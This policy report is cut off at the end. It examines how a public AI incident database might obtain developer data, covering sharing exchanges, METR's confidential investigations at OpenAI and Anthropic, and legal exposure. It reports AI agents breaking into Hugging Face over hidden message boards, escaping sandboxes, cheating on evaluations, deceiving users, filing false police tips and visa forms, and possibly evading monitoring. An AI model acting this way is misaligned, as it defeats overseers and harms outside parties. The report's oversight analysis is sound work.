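| Could a public database join? | It could apply | Not on present terms | Probably, as a research body |
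| What could it publish? | Probably no individual records | Nothing it received | Public reports and recommendations |

### A public database as a member

The AIID could apply to MITRE now by submitting an incident. It has many incidents to offer, though nearly all are already public. If MITRE accepted the application, the AIID's editors would receive anonymised records, which they should assume they may not republish because MITRE describes the data as protected. The records could still help them find public sources. For example, several reports of attacks on one type of customer-service agent might lead an editor to search court filings and the local press for cases involving that product.

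This makes it hard to prove where a fact came from. Suppose an editor reads in the exchange that a hospital's AI system exposed patient data, and a month later a newspaper reports what looks like the same event. If the editor then names the hospital's supplier, other members may suspect a leak even if the name came from the newspaper. The database could avoid this by limiting access to the exchange to one person who doesn't edit related records, and by logging the public source and date for every fact it adds. That separation would be difficult with a staff as small as the AIID's.

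The Forum's agreement is much less useful to a database. Membership is for companies, publication is not a permitted use, and the planned expansion begins with other frontier developers. The Forum could still release totals without admitting new members. If its members recorded 40 cases of agents entering outside systems in a quarter and the public databases held six of them, outsiders would know that they were seeing about 15% of the recorded cases. That figure would mean little unless both sides counted incidents the same way and removed duplicates. The Forum would also need to widen its categories, since it now collects information about threats and weaknesses more than about incidents.

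SAFE would suit a database best if the drafters kept the 30-day public report, which a database could use without access to the confidential evidence. SAFE could assign each case a reference number at the start and put it on everything the member publishes, so an editor could link the first notice to the 90-day update. The AIID would then have a dated, factual source from the company, which it rarely gets today.

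Full membership would let the editors learn of each case earlier, but they would have to keep it confidential. Because the database exists to publish, a right to receive the public reports and quarterly totals is more useful to it than membership. The editors could ask for that right during the comment process, which is open to anyone.

### Proposals for a wider centre

Some proposals would give AI a permanent information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), as other industries have. An ISAC collects threat warnings from companies in one sector and distributes them to the other companies in that sector. FS-ISAC does this for finance and was one of MITRE's collaborators. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure.

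In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents came second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The ranking shows that experts want better sharing, but it does not help a designer decide whether the public should see any of the results.

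An ISAC would probably resemble the MITRE and Forum exchanges, with companies as members and a focus on security threats. A public database might supply it with leads, but the ISAC would have little reason to collect cases of bad medical advice or self-harm unless its founders included them in its remit.

Federal initiatives have also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to centralize the work of finding, checking and fixing vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes how the university's CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, could contribute to that work. CERT/CC plans to take in reports from a system called FLARE-AI and issue CVEs, standard identifiers that let every affected company refer to the same flaw.

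Krell doubts that this approach fits AI agents. He argues that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there may be no patch to issue and no identifier to publish, because the failure lies in behaviour that varies from run to run. He is probably right about many agent incidents, but if the agent got out through faulty software, that software can have a CVE and a patch. An exchange would need to record both the faulty software and the behaviour that led the agent to exploit it.

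FLARE-AI is more open than any of the members' exchanges. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it in July as open-source software, described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). It lets anyone report a flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system and sends the report to everyone who needs it, putting into practice the shared routing that Longpre and others had proposed a year earlier. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A public database could ask to become a recipient without joining a closed group, though it would get reports from outsiders and would not see the developers' logs.

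Governments may also set up their own exchange. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which interested countries and other parties would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. He pointed out that businesses and governments using AI also see serious failures and near misses, many of which do not have to be reported. Most current safety information comes from developers, and the pilot could check it against reports from these users. The pilot could also borrow categories from the public databases, whose operators have spent years learning where those categories fail.

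## Confidential access to a developer's own incidents

In an exchange, each company chooses which incidents to send. A developer can instead let one outside body read its internal records and question its staff, on condition that the body does not publish the developer's secrets. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do and what risks result, made several such arrangements in 2026 and published many of the terms.

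METR's agreements with developers are the closest examples of what an incident database could ask for, though METR keeps only a small catalogue of incidents and does not run a public database. The terms changed considerably within months. In June METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish an evaluation, and in October Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings.

### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

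In February and March 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It also supplied unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI internally.
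2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report on all four.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them it was giving notice, not asking for permission. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information the companies offered. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements.

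In return, METR let any company withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. A company lost this option once it approved some of its unpublished information for release. Approval came after the private report, so a company could read METR's findings and then withdraw. The public report would look the same if a fifth developer had done this, so outsiders cannot tell whether any did. The four companies that stayed may have had less to hide than any that left.

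Companies could also redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

To make up for this, METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, assuring readers that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This helps readers decide whether to trust those conclusions, but it is less useful to a database editor, because the companies could have removed a date, a model name or a count of similar cases without affecting what METR concluded about rogue deployments.

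METR said that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent-exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A public database could hardly adopt that last restriction, because its users look up incidents by developer.

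### The 44 incidents

For the same report, METR collected cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them, from three kinds of source:

| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for cases, and METR kept every one described in enough detail |
| METR's tests of models that companies shared | 18 | METR picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating |
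| Companies in the pilot | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

Fewer than 5% of the incidents came privately from the companies, even though all four had agreed to give METR unusual access. The companies may have told METR about others that they would not let it publish. METR also warns that there could be much more severe incidents that the companies did not report or did not catch.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. This reflects how much Anthropic publishes about its models' misbehaviour and isn't evidence that they misbehave more than Google's or Meta's.

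METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 for part of the scoring, although seven of the incidents came from that model's system card.

The two anonymous cases would be awkward for the AIID, whose records name the developer and the system. With both fields empty, an editor could not connect a later news story to the record. If the company later disclosed the event under its own name, the database might count it twice. A reference number known only to the company and the editor would prevent double counting without revealing the company to anyone else.

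### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

A month after the pilot report, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, conducted under stricter terms than the pilot. OpenAI provided the model, its raw reasoning, updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot, and information about incidents inside the company. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post.

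In a footnote, METR (2026) explained that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR said the review had led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on unpublished information, and advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

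That legal right could have applied to METR's main finding. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond existing ones, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were unpublished, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

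Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this power. But if OpenAI's lawyers had insisted on the contract's terms, METR could not have enforced the informal understanding, and a public database in the same position would have no better protection.

METR found the incidents OpenAI had told it about somewhat reassuring, because they showed that the company's monitoring was catching misbehaviour. But fewer reports about a future model would not necessarily be good news, METR wrote, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. It said an evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model is misbehaving less or evading detection, and an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide that access.

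### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, METR published a proposal for investigating such events. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and examine the most serious cases in depth. Investigators would mainly try to establish what motivated the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would run the investigations or at least review them closely.

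The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned only two days, at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about how it had compiled the data and what was missing.

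#### What METR could ask

The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only for testing, or not intend them for release at all?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
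7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely matched questions in METR's July proposal, but the agreement excluded three other topics in it: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the company's planned repairs.

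OpenAI also set the period METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, and METR's evidence supported that. But OpenAI also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. METR could not investigate either of these. An AIID editor could use the report to describe the attack on Hugging Face, but would need other sources to decide whether the earlier and later events belong in the same record.

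#### What METR could see

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and raw reasoning. On the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. In all, METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

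METR then tested whether the collection was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It also estimated that the transcripts included a little over 90% of what those agents did there, because many had small gaps.

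The operators of a public database could run a similar check on a developer's data by counting how many of the incidents they already knew about from other sources appeared in it. This would be a stronger check than METR's because both of METR's datasets came from OpenAI, so comparing them was better at revealing accidental gaps than deliberate ones.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request any further data. They also could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable to its own researchers as well.

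METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR found errors in the model's analysis, suspected it was too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that the model had lied. A database with the AIID's budget would probably depend on the developer in the same way to analyse this much data.

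#### What METR could publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, and METR again put a redaction summary statement at the top. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the gaps noted in the text. One of these gaps is missing context about how the main model was trained and used.

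METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words came from an agent. An incident database could use the same convention to describe what a transcript contains without printing it.

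METR also left out the names of some outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. If any of these services were harmed, an incident editor would most want their names.

OpenAI commented on more than secrets, and in response METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR said it was aware that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions on the seven questions.

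Even on these terms, METR established facts that nobody could have got from news reports. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI wrote its own report, which drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not see it before publication or check its claims.

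### The investigation at Anthropic

METR's next agreement covered the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests. The agreement became public on 9 September and ran for an initial eight weeks, extendable if both sides agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR could read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. OpenAI had limited its investigation to an 18-day period, so these terms gave METR more room to look for a wider pattern.

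The agreement was useful to Anthropic almost immediately. The company's July search of its test runs had found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Finding it required no analysis by METR. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

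Anthropic also changed its account of the first three incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures and said its models appeared to believe their real targets were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own earlier claims had been too strong. An editor who had recorded the July explanation as fact would have had to correct it within six weeks.

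Greg Casar, a member of Congress, had less success getting the same material. He asked Anthropic for its logs of the incidents in August, and complained in a follow-up letter dated 2 September that the company had not released them (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). He added that Anthropic had not addressed how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR would have wide access to transcripts. The company released one transcript publicly, from the incident that concerned it most.

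METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early November. On 5 November, after an 11-week investigation, it published a report about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work was separate from the incident investigation.

The November report shows how much detail a developer can allow others to publish. METR gave the months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, and referred to them by codenames different from those used inside the company. A developer could let a database do the same with an internal model that caused an incident. Readers could then follow that model across records without learning its real name.

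### Embedded evaluators

By September 2026, a METR researcher had already spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how well the company monitored its own AI agents. The researcher had access to internal systems, according to METR's *Progress Report*. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did similar work at OpenAI for three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*. The researchers found new weaknesses in the monitoring at both companies. However, these were short projects with a set task, and they did not give METR a standing right to follow incidents as they happened.

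On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

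#### Anthropic's terms

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, in difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

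The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

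Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

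A public incident database would probably start at the first level, as SecureBio did. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review, so an evaluator can apparently move up. But in the meantime, a database that accepted first-level terms would give Anthropic the right to approve its records.

Even at the third level, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The limit on customer data excludes most of the harm to ordinary users that the AIID records. If a chatbot tells a man to stop taking his heart medication, METR could not read the conversation or count others like it, because the conversation is customer data. It could, however, investigate an agent that broke out of a test.

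The limit on legally privileged information could also restrict what METR sees, depending on how Anthropic applies it. If the company's lawyers direct an internal investigation, the findings may be privileged, and METR might get the transcripts without the company's analysis of what went wrong.

#### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for the first phase of its own programme. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI did not mention that promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

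Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI will use the programme as a step towards fuller access. For a public database, the terms of each agreement matter more than whether the company calls the arrangement "embedded". An assessor with a narrow task may never come across an incident outside that task, even with strong publication rights.

### The dispute over METR's independence

METR's critics drew much of their material from its own admissions. One commenter on the pilot report thought the footnote about silent exits and restraint might be its most important part, explaining, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

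In September, before Anthropic had announced METR's terms, Gyges argued more broadly that METR was too close to Anthropic, that it had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

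METR's finances resolve only part of this problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies give it access and tokens. In August it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need fees from the companies and can hire more people. But donations do not prevent friendships between evaluators and the people they assess, and they cannot restore METR's on-site access if Anthropic ends the arrangement. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its government supervisor.

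METR and its critics disagree less about formal oversight than it might seem. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it said much the same about the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. It defends both as ways to learn how outside assessment can work before anyone formally requires it, and it wants clearer standards in future assessments for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Gyges objects to presenting such arrangements as a real check on a company, because he thinks this could help the company avoid proper oversight.

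Events since the pilot give METR's approach some support. In October, METR got a much stronger right to publish from Anthropic than it had accepted from OpenAI in June. The companies may also have come to need METR more than the commenter assumed, because they promised the public after the summer's break-ins that outsiders would check their work. Still, the two sets of terms come from different companies, and the better terms may have resulted more from public pressure that summer than from METR being accommodating.

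METR's account of its own restraint is specific enough to be useful, but outsiders cannot check it because only METR and the companies know what it left out. The right to challenge redactions publicly could give outsiders a way to check. If METR disputes a redaction that Anthropic wants and keeps its access afterwards, Gyges's argument will be weaker.

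## What a developer gains and risks

Suppose that whenever a record names a developer's chatbot, the AIID asks the developer for the model version, the safeguards in force and the number of similar conversations. The editors can't offer the kind of technical assessment that METR produces in return for access, so the safety team would want to know what it would gain by answering. The company's lawyers would ask who else might read the answers.

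### What the safety team could gain

Of the possible benefits to a developer, early warning has the best evidence. Matias and Zhang point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. OpenAI's public announcement may have prompted them to look, so this is evidence for disclosure in general, but it doesn't show that a private agreement would have warned anyone sooner.

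A database could add to this by showing cases from several companies together. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that companies that see multiple incidents can investigate the root cause. This is plausible, but the first developer to sign would benefit little, because until a second one joins, the database can only send back public records that the developer can already download for free.

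Outsiders also notice failures that a company's own monitoring misses. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Between May and August, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. In both cases, the outside recipient might have complained earlier. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that developers disclosed some agent breakouts only after independent researchers found them.

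A database might not have received reports of these cases, because a police officer reading a false tip has no obvious way to tell that a model wrote it.

There is reasonable evidence that outside analysis helps. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how academics, online sceptics and employees of rival companies examined the Hugging Face attack within days. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, asked how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the prompts created, and how far the models differed from public ones. METR later investigated some of the same points inside OpenAI. The AIID's editors would mainly contribute knowledge of comparable cases, because few of them could analyse an agent's transcripts at that level.

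The remaining gains are mostly asserted without evidence. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. He compared AI with aviation, where customers can find out how safe flying is per mile. Nobody appears to have tested whether such statistics protect responsible AI companies. The protection also depends on competitors publishing theirs, because a company that reports 30 harmful conversations per billion may look worse than a rival that reports nothing.

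Jeanmarie also argues that taking part would help in court, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements has documented its due diligence. She cites no case in which this worked. A plaintiff could use the same documents to show that the company had read a warning and failed to act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thought that such reporting could invite litigation.

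It is just as hard to show that sharing earns a developer credibility with regulators. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, then cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites. He gave Anthropic no credit for coming forward, though no penalty seems to have followed.

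Insurance may eventually provide a more concrete reward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared incident database from public and private data. Ordinary policies now cover most AI risk without pricing it, and a developer with a documented record might more easily get explicit cover. The paper's co-authors include McGregor and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed does not mean they endorse every claim. The paper also warns that models change too fast for past losses to predict future ones, which limits how much a good incident record could lower a premium.

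### What the lawyers would worry about

Lawsuits are the largest worry, but an agreement also creates risks for a company that nobody ever sues.

**Trade secrets.** An incident report may reveal what an unreleased model can do, how training produced a behaviour, or what level of activity triggers an alarm. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement usually counts as such a step, but publication ends the protection. Naming the model version reveals little, but a count of harmful conversations could reveal how many people use the product if the company has also published the share of conversations that are harmful.

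**Users' data.** Conversations about illness or suicide are among the most sensitive material a chatbot company holds. Under the EU's data protection law, the developer would need a legal basis to share one with a database, and a separate exception if it contains health information. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications providers may disclose without consent, but how it applies to chatbots is unsettled. Deleting the user's name may not protect them if the details of the conversation identify them. The developer can resolve much of this by getting the user's consent, or avoid most of it by sharing only the number of incidents.

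**Antitrust claims.** US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition, and regulators may suspect such an agreement when competitors exchange sensitive plans. A developer creates little risk by answering a non-profit's questions about a past incident. The risk grows if the database passes one company's release dates or capabilities to another, or if developers use it to agree on which products to delay. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but their statement did not cover records of chatbot harm.

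**Bad publicity.** Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that don't, while reporting stays mostly voluntary. This worry has the clearest evidence of those listed here. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the false tip. Anthropic also accounts for most of the public cases in METR's catalogue because it publishes more about its models' misbehaviour. A rival that had the same failures but didn't disclose them would avoid both the criticism and the catalogue entries.

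### How an incident report becomes evidence

The developer's safety team might investigate the case of the man who stopped taking his heart medication on a chatbot's advice and spent four days in hospital in July. Suppose its report said: "The May update weakened the medical safeguard. We found 30 similar conversations in June and postponed the fix until August." Those sentences could help him in a US court.

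1. **He sues.** For negligence, he must show that the company owed him a duty of care, failed in it and thereby caused his injury. For product liability, he would generally try to show that the chatbot was defective.
2. **His lawyers ask for documents.** This is discovery, in which each side can make the other hand over relevant material unless a legal protection applies. The company must preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and an editor's message that alleges an injury could help to show when it should have expected one.
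3. **The report fills the gaps in his case.** The first sentence identifies a defect and supports his claim about the cause. The second shows that the company knew of the danger before he was hurt, which makes his injury foreseeable. His lawyers would present the postponed fix as a choice to leave users at risk, and might ask for punitive damages.
4. **He uses it at trial.** Courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. Federal rules stop him from using the August repair to prove negligence, but many courts do not extend that rule to the investigation behind the repair.

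Without the report, he would have screenshots, medical records and perhaps an expert who tries to reproduce the advice on a model that has since changed. He could still question the engineers under oath, but he would have to work out what to ask.

#### What privilege covers

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of getting legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that the May update weakened a safeguard, the conversation may be privileged, but the update log is not, and the engineer must still answer questions about the update.

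A second protection, the work-product doctrine, covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker for factual material, which an opponent can sometimes obtain by showing a substantial need.

A company can lose attorney–client privilege or work-product protection by sharing a document. If it gives a lawyer's memo to an incident database, the memo is no longer confidential, and a court will probably treat the privilege as waived. A non-disclosure agreement doesn't usually prevent this. Most federal appeals courts have also refused to let companies share privileged material with a regulator and keep the privilege against everyone else. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company normally loses it only by giving the document to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. Giving the document to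 an organisation that exists to publish incidents would probably make that much more likely. In some cases the waiver also extends to other documents on the same subject.

Ordinary logs and model versions are not legally privileged, so the company loses no privilege by sharing them. But sharing them could encourage lawsuits. Discovery begins only after somebody sues, while a published count of 30 similar conversations might prompt the users involved to call a lawyer.

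#### The Capital One ruling

In 2019 Capital One, a US bank, disclosed that a hacker had obtained data on about 106 million people. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, for help with breaches. After the attack, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report first to the law firm, and the report then went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountants.

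Customers sued and asked for the report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The judges ruled this way because they concluded that Mandiant would have written a similar report even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The earlier contract covered the same work, Capital One had first paid for it as a business expense, and the wide circulation suggested that the bank needed the report for ordinary business.

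The court based its ruling on why the report was written, not on waiver. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it is a warning to a developer that plans to put a lawyer's name on every incident review. A standing agreement to send such reviews to a database would make them look even more routine.

Companies can better protect legal analysis from discovery by running two separate investigations. After a data breach, the retailer Target had one team investigate to inform its lawyers and another investigate for ordinary business reasons. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota largely protected the first team's work. An AI developer could have its engineers write a factual account for safety purposes and keep legal analysis in a separate document. The factual account would remain open to discovery, so it should contain findings the engineers can support, without speculation about fault.

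The risk therefore depends heavily on what the database asks for:

| Material | Does privilege normally protect it? | What sharing could add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and dates | No | Little, since a plaintiff could obtain them anyway |
| Number of similar conversations | Not the underlying data; perhaps an analysis made for lawyers | Evidence that the company knew of a pattern, and a prompt for other lawsuits |
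| User's transcript | No | A privacy claim, unless the user consents |
| Engineers' account of the cause | Usually not, if they would have written it anyway | Evidence of a defect, its cause and what the company knew |
| Lawyers' assessment of liability | Yes | Probable loss of the privilege |
| A safety test based on the incident | Usually not | Little if it omits the case, though it may show that the company knew of the danger |

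### McGregor's argument for involving lawyers

McGregor sees this legal exposure as the main reason companies have not joined the federation of incident collections he hoped for. He argued in June 2026 that tort law compensates people for harm, and that an AI incident record documents harm by definition. The companies best able to explain a failure therefore have the strongest reason not to put their explanation in writing.

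McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Character.AI had settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and product liability suits against OpenAI were accumulating. These cases show that the threat is real but not how often an internal incident report decides a case, and McGregor gives no figures on that.

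McGregor wants in-house lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements "in a way that does not increase corporate liabilities". In the medication case, the lawyers would read the account of the May update and the 30 conversations, and the engineers would receive a requirement that the chatbot must not advise anyone to stop prescribed medication and must refer them to a doctor. He is working with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, on how to organise this.

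Involving a lawyer does not guarantee legal privilege. A court will look at whether people consulted the lawyer for legal advice or merely copied them into engineering work. The EU's highest court held in 2010 that communications with in-house lawyers were not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. A developer would need advice on whether the same applies when the Commission investigates AI incidents.

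The larger objection is that this keeps the lesson private. The company fixes its own chatbot, but a competitor never hears that a routine update weakened a medical safeguard, and the public never learns about the 30 other conversations. A database cannot count incidents that companies record only as requirements. McGregor would presumably accept much of this, since he still hopes companies and governments will build a blameless reporting culture like aviation's. His advice is for companies that would otherwise write nothing down.

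As a compromise, a developer could give a database the requirement, or a test based on it, without the account of what went wrong. Other companies could run the test on their own models. This would share part of the lesson at lower legal risk, but researchers would still lack the date, the cause and the number of people affected.

### How reporting laws change the choice

When a company must report an incident to a government, it has to write an account of it and can then decide whether to give some of the same facts to a database. For incidents below the legal threshold, the company still decides whether to tell anyone.

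| Law or process | Position in November 2026 | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same category of incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, and the European Commission can enforce the duties on developers | "Serious incidents", within 2 to 15 days under the code |
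| H.R. 9333 | Bill in the US Congress | Nothing yet |
| White House process | Under design since October 2026 | Nothing binding yet |

#### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

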